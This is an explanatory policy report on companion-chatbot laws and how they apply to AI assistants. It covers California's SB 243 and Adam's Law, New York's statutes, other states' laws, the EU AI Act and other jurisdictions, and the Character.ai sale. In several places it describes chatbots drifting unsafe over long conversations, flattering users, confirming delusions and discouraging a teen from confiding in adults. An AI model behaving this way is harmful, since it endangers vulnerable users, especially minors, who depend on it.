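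In October, a coalition of 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for nine binding conditions on any buyer of Character.ai, including age checks that don't rely on a typed birth date, limits on minors' open-ended chats, crisis safeguards and the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the draft contract for bidders left out all nine. On November 20, the coalition, which had grown to 41 states and the District, formally objected to the sale to Smirks and Pangs.

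The court has an independent privacy expert, Lucy Thomson, who advises on "the consumer privacy implications of any sale," according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Nobody seems to be responsible for checking whether the buyer can run the app safely. The judge could use the order approving the sale to require the buyer to keep the current restrictions until it has tested a replacement, and to employ enough people to review dangerous chats. These conditions might lower the price and leave less for creditors, including injured users. They would still be worth imposing, because preventing new injuries matters more than a somewhat larger payment for past ones.

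The states want users to be able to delete their data before the sale, and they want the court to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on it. These measures would protect privacy but could hurt safety, because a teenager's chat log may be the only evidence of what a character told them. The court could let users download a copy before deleting anything. It could also have an independent custodian keep the excluded chats under seal, with the model versions that produced them, until the deadlines for lawsuits have passed.

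## Checking an assistant against the laws on chatbots

Court rulings and contracts mostly determine who pays after a chat assistant has harmed someone. A growing number of statutes set duties in advance, and some let a regulator act before anyone is harmed. Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). It lists the laws of New York, California and Hawaii as already in force and the other nine as taking effect in 2027.

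A company can check its assistant against any of these laws by working through five questions:

1. Does the law cover this product, judging by what the assistant can do as well as how the company markets it?
2. Which users, such as minors, trigger additional duties?
3. What must the company build into the product?
4. What must it publish, report or keep on file?
5. Who can enforce the law, and how large is the penalty?

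The company that offers the chatbot to the public, which the statutes usually call the operator, is responsible for compliance no matter whose model it uses (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). A small firm that licenses a model therefore can't pass these duties to the developer, although the law firm Orrick's overview, *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), warns that such firms may have little insight into what the product can do.

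### California's SB 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

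The operator has two duties regardless of the user's age. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give a clear notice that it isn't one. The operator also may not let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details online.

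If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Requiring knowledge weakens these protections, because a company that never asks about age may know very little about which users are minors.

From July 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they issued, and the office will publish the data. The number of referrals won't show whether a protocol works unless operators also report how many referrals the conversations called for.

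Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Suppose a user mentions suicidal thoughts in 40 messages and the assistant gives a referral after only 25 of them. If a court counted each omission as a violation, the minimum would be:

15 × $1,000 = $15,000

If the court instead treated the faulty protocol as a single violation, the amount would be $1,000. A bereaved family would normally claim actual damages, which would be far higher.

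### New York's companion law

New York's law took effect two months earlier, on November 5, 2025, but its definition is narrower. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The system must do this by remembering earlier sessions to personalize the exchange, asking emotional questions that the user didn't prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

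New York's duties for AI companions don't depend on the user's age. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) forbids operating one without a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to a crisis service. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user isn't talking to a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

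The New York Legislature's *Section 1703* (2025) lets only the attorney general enforce these duties, so users cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $15,000 a day, so a company that ran a companion for 90 days without a protocol could owe $1.35 million. The attorney general can also go to court when a violation is about to happen, whereas California's SB 243 requires an injury first.

A reminder every three hours comes too late for most users, because very few sessions last that long and safeguards can weaken much sooner.

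### A general assistant used as a companion

ChatGPT probably falls under California's definition. It can remember earlier chats, it sounds human, and many people talk to it about their lives. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) analyzes a newer California statute with the same definition and concludes that the definition is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots because it depends on what a system can do. OpenAI could cite the exemption for productivity tools, but that covers only bots with no other use.

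New York's companion law applies less clearly to ChatGPT. ChatGPT meets the part of the definition about memory and can discuss personal matters. It is less clear whether it asks unprompted emotional questions, and a company could train its model not to ask them in order to stay outside the law. OpenAI could also argue that it designed ChatGPT mainly for work and research. Its advertising would then become evidence, since promoting ChatGPT as a confidant would undermine that argument.

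The same problem affects businesses that never thought of their chatbots as companions. A retailer's assistant that remembers customers and chats about their day could meet some legal definitions of a companion chatbot. The retailer can avoid most of the risk by limiting the assistant to discussing the store's products.

A company that is unsure whether a chatbot law covers its assistant should assume that it does. Notices and crisis referrals take little effort and are useful even if the law doesn't apply. The decision is harder for laws that require time limits or age checks, because adults are worse off if the company applies these unnecessarily.

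### New duties toward minors in 2027

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a second law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. Named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, it sets much more detailed rules for operators that allow minors. The text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Asking users to type in a birth date is unlikely to be enough, since Eichen and Leong report that the attorney general's proposed rules reject self-declaration.

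From July 1, 2027, an operator that lets minors use its chatbot must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified version, and reduce those it finds. Default settings turn off memory and push notifications and limit a minor to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these four settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behavior, including excessive flattery, romantic interest, claims of being conscious, and discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health or safety concern.

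The time limits are stricter than any reminder, but they still allow a long conversation. A teenager could send 40 messages in an hour, far more than the few turns it took for some assistants to weaken in tests. The daily limit also applies to each company separately, so a teenager who reaches it on one app can switch to another company's.

One clause lets a company turn memory on by default for users aged 16 or 17 if it has effective guardrails against "degradation" of its child safety measures. Its examples of such guardrails include "research-backed technical controls, including limits on multiturn conversations." The clause is unusually close to the problem OpenAI described in August 2025, but it is a condition for offering memory, so it doesn't apply to one very long chat with memory off. The law's definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety, so a company could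 presumably keep notes like OpenAI's safety summaries.

Press accounts of the law differ from its text on two points. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The statute lets companies choose between alerting a linked parent and connecting the child directly to a crisis line. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it doesn't allow users under 18. Anthropic avoids most of the law's duties, but like any operator that excludes minors, it must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so.

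The dates also appear to leave a six-month gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special protections for minors when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the replacements don't start until July 1. In between, neither statute would require break reminders for minors in California, but a company should keep the reminders running during that time.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue, though a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress. If an operator learns that a child died or seriously injured themselves because of the conversations, it must preserve the relevant chats for at least three years. This will help families who would otherwise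 have to rely on the company to decide what to keep.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second New York law on October 28, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes a definition broad enough to cover almost any assistant that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses," although news reports describe the law as one on companion chatbots. A research or customer service tool is exempt only if it can't respond on other subjects. The second law could therefore cover ChatGPT even if the first doesn't.

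The second law bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors and for users whose age the company hasn't checked, including pretending to be human, building emotional dependency and encouraging self-harm (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026). The ban applies at any point in a conversation, so a company can't defend a harmful reply at the 60th turn by showing that the first 59 were safe. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A court could also shut down the chatbot or order the company to destroy data (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, leaving companies only two months to prepare. They must offer several ways to check age, including one that doesn't require government identification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

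The homework tutor that failed at the 60th turn can discuss a student's personal problems, so it may count as a companion in California even though the education company sells it for schoolwork. Adam's Law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use, but it has no such exemption for high schools. The user is 15, so the one-hour limit would apply by default, and the tutor's agreement that a counselor wouldn't understand could break the rule against discouraging children from confiding in adults. Either the education company or the school could be the operator, depending on who makes the tutor available, and their contract should specify who carries out each duty.

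### What the other states require

Ten states besides California and New York passed companion chatbot laws in 2026: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill. Like the first California and New York laws, all ten require disclosure that the user is talking to AI and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

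The laws differ most in which services they cover. Eichen and Leong find that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any public service that mainly simulates human conversation, whether or not it sustains a relationship. Tobey and colleagues add Connecticut to this group. These five states' laws very likely cover a general assistant.

Reminder intervals also differ. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for all users, while Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require this only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. A company can meet all these interval requirements by reminding minors every hour and everyone else every three hours.

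The crisis protocols cover different dangers. Connecticut and Rhode Island include violence toward others, and Georgia and Washington include eating disorders. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a stronger response to users in repeated or severe crisis. In Oregon, clinical best practices must guide the assistant's response when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after it has given them a hotline number. This is one of the few provisions written for the later turns of a conversation, and many assistants would fail it if they only repeated the number.

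Connecticut has the strictest test for minors. A company may not offer them a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. California's legislature passed a similar bill, *AB 1064* (2025), but Newsom vetoed it because he feared that it could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. His fear had some basis, because even a perfect test result can't rule out rare failures, so no company can prove that its assistant is incapable of a harmful reply. Connecticut's courts will have to decide how likely a failure must be before it counts as foreseeable.

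Sources also disagree on when Connecticut's law takes effect. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives October 1, 2026, while Tobey and colleagues give 2027. A company should act as if the law were in force until it has confirmed the date for each provision.

Injured users can sue under the Oregon and Washington laws, which take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Orrick expects the new laws to bring statutory damages and possibly class actions, in which one case covers many users. Other states leave enforcement mainly to the attorney general.

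Some states without a full companion law still regulate what chatbots do. Texas prohibits the use of AI to encourage self-harm or violence, according to ABA Journal's *State Regulation*, and New Hampshire has extended its child endangerment law to chatbots. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight laws that deal only with mental health chatbots and name Nevada, Utah and Illinois as the first three states to pass one. A company that markets an assistant for emotional support has to check these laws too.

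### The EU AI Act

Several parts of the European Union's AI Act apply to companion chatbots, though the EU has no separate law for them. Since February 2025 the act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

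A companion chatbot that used guilt to keep a suicidal teenager from logging off could break both bans. Conversational drift is harder to fit under them, because nobody designed the assistant to manipulate anyone. The act does not require intent to harm, and an effect on behavior can be enough. But a regulator would have to show a manipulative or deceptive technique, and ordinary agreement with a user's mistaken belief may not qualify. A company that keeps training a model with a reward it knows produces manipulation would have a weaker defense than one whose model fails unexpectedly.

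Since August 2026 the act has also required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It does not require chatbots to remind people every few hours.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties, including providing technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model. If a model has "systemic risk", its developer must also test it against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes such risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the model would fall below the threshold.

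The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Its safety chapter names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and mentions persuasion over multiple turns. But the definition of this risk concentrates on influence over large populations or powerful decision-makers, so a developer could assess election propaganda thoroughly and learn little about how its assistant affects a user with a growing delusion. The code's reporting rules fit such a case better, since they cover a single death or serious harm to a person's mental health if the model was involved.

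The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Of these powers, testing matters most for long conversations, because the Commission can choose its own scenarios instead of relying on the developer's. National authorities generally enforce the manipulation ban.

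### Britain, China and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots. It applies to a service if users can share chatbots or their output with each other, or if the chatbot searches several websites. An app on which one person talks privately to one chatbot can fall outside the act, even though dangerous attachments are most likely to develop there. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the act's duties on illegal content, which includes encouraging suicide, to all chatbots. An app outside the act has no such duties until that promise becomes law. Services already covered can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue.

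China has gone further, with rules on generative AI in force since August 2023 and separate rules for human-like chatbots that took effect on July 15, 2026. The December 2025 draft of the chatbot rules called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human takeover if a user spoke of suicide, and a safety assessment of services with more than a million registered users. A human takeover could break a harmful pattern that the model can't detect, but a company would need enough trained staff at all hours. These measures also require close monitoring of private chats, which is more dangerous where the state can punish people for their opinions.

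Australia uses industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner can enforce. Since March 2026 they have required companion chatbots to keep minors away from sexual conversations and from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. The codes set broader content duties for a private chatbot than Britain's act does, but they do little for adults.

### The federal response in the United States

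In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots used as companions (The Answer Detroit, *California governor signs law to protect kids*). It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test for harm to children, monitor it after release and make money from engagement. The agency is collecting information and has not accused the companies of breaking the law through these orders. It doesn't appear to have published its findings, which could include the internal results on long conversations that companies leave out of their system cards.

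Congress has not passed a chatbot safety law. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require all users to prove their age. The AI LEAD Act would make it easier to sue under product liability law. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would place a duty of care on chatbot developers.

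The ABA Journal reports that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order's plan for a national law made an exception for child safety, so state rules protecting minors are less at risk than those covering adults.

### Notices, protocols and proof

The table compares the main duties in the American and European laws:

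| Law | Whom it protects | Main duties | Rules relevant to long conversations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | All users | AI notice where needed, crisis protocol, yearly reports from July 2027 | Three-hour reminders for known minors, until January 2027 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| California Adam's Law (mostly from July 2027) | Minors | Risk assessment, measures against 14 behaviors, audits | One-hour sessions by default; guardrails if memory is on by default at 16 or 17 | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation, plus damages |
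| New York companion law | All users | AI notice, crisis protocol | Notice every three hours | $15,000 a day |
| New York law on minors (from January 2027) | Minors and users of unchecked age | No features in 12 unsafe categories | Ban applies at any point in a conversation | $25,000 per violation |
| Ten other states | All users, usually with more for minors | AI notice, crisis protocol | Periodic reminders in most; stronger response to repeated crises in three | Varies |
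| EU manipulation ban | Everyone | No harmful manipulation | None specific | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU rules for systemic-risk models | The public | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Code signatories assess manipulation over multiple turns | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Nearly all the American laws require notices and crisis protocols, but no law in the table sets a safe-response rate that an assistant must maintain at the 50th turn. An operator can satisfy much of SB 243 with a well-written protocol and a working hotline message, even if it has tested the assistant only on single replies. A plaintiff could argue that a protocol that stops working after 40 turns isn't one "for preventing" harmful content, but would have to establish this in court after the injury.

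New York's law on minors comes closer to a guarantee because it bans unsafe features throughout a conversation, which gives companies a strong reason to run long tests. But it doesn't require companies to prove in advance that failures are rare, so the attorney general may learn about a failure only when a family complains.

Adam's Law requires more evidence than the other state laws do. The risk assessment must summarize the company's evaluations and describe its methods, and a company that relied only on public benchmarks must justify that choice. But the law sets no minimum conversation length or number of conversations, so a company could comply by running three-turn tests and describing them honestly.

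Outside auditors could expose such weak tests, because they must report how the company tested its protective measures. *California Is Cracking Down on ‘Companion Chatbots’ With This New Law* (Rumage, 2025) reports that lawmakers dropped audits from SB 243 before passing it, so their return is a gain. But the first audits of existing chatbots aren't due until January 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's new owner, which bid about $32 million for the app, would presumably be exempt until then.

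Lawmakers could close most of this gap with a short amendment requiring companies to test whole conversations at several lengths, report the highest failure rate that is plausible given the results, and repeat the tests after each major update. Lawmakers wouldn't have to set an acceptable rate for every product, but regulators could see which companies had never tested conversations past the fifth turn.

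### Should companies have a general duty of care?

An earlier, broader version of California's Adam's Law would have required operators to ensure that a companion chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of covered harm to a minor, according to the bill's history published by CalMatters (2026). The final version, which OpenAI supported, dropped this duty and the right to seek punitive damages. Forlini reports tense negotiations involving OpenAI and other companies, but her source wouldn't say which points were most contentious.

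The best argument for a general duty is that lawmakers can't list every way an assistant may cause harm. Adam's Law prohibits excessive flattery and claims of consciousness, but the 14 behaviors it prohibits don't include calmly confirming a delusion. It also wouldn't have covered Allan Brooks, because he was an adult. Under a general duty, a company would have to deal with any danger it could reasonably foresee, including one that researchers discovered after the law passed.

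Adam's Law keeps part of the duty by requiring operators to reasonably reduce every risk that their own assessment identifies. Children can't sue over this provision, since their right to sue covers only the more specific rules. The provision also gives operators an incentive to identify fewer risks, which a duty based on the risks they should have identified would remove.

**Speech.** A general duty raises the same free-speech problem as the lawsuits, since a company may bar its chatbot from discussing difficult subjects to avoid penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online services assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material, because it probably violated the First Amendment. A company could challenge the risk assessments in Adam's Law on similar grounds. As in the lawsuits, the state could more easily defend duties that don't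 depend on what the chatbot says, such as testing and human review.

Companies also object that "reasonable" is too vague to guide an engineer, but courts have applied the same standard to doctors and carmakers in negligence cases for generations. The objection is stronger where a penalty applies to each affected child and no court has yet interpreted the law. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of adequate tests. Following them should count in a company's favor but not protect it completely, because complete protection would leave companies no reason to fix dangers the examples missed.

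The cost to small firms is a more serious objection. The American Innovators Network argued in the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1119 that the bill would burden startups disproportionately. If thorough long-conversation tests cost $200,000, a company earning $500 million would spend 0.04% of its revenue on them, while one earning $1 million would spend 20%. But exempting small firms would leave their users less protected, and a companion app made by a few people can be as dangerous to each user as ChatGPT. Lawmakers could instead lower the cost by letting firms share test conversations and reuse a developer's results for parts they haven't changed. Adam's Law already allows one assessment for several comparable chatbots.

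The objection about conflicting state rules is stronger against general duties than specific ones. A company can meet a dozen states' reminder rules by following the strictest, and Eichen and Leong find that the state laws are more alike than different. But it can't do the same if juries in a dozen states reach different conclusions about what was reasonable. This favors one federal duty of care over many state ones, provided that Congress doesn't use it to cancel stronger protections. Replacing New York's ban or California's audits with a weak national law would simplify compliance but make users less safe.
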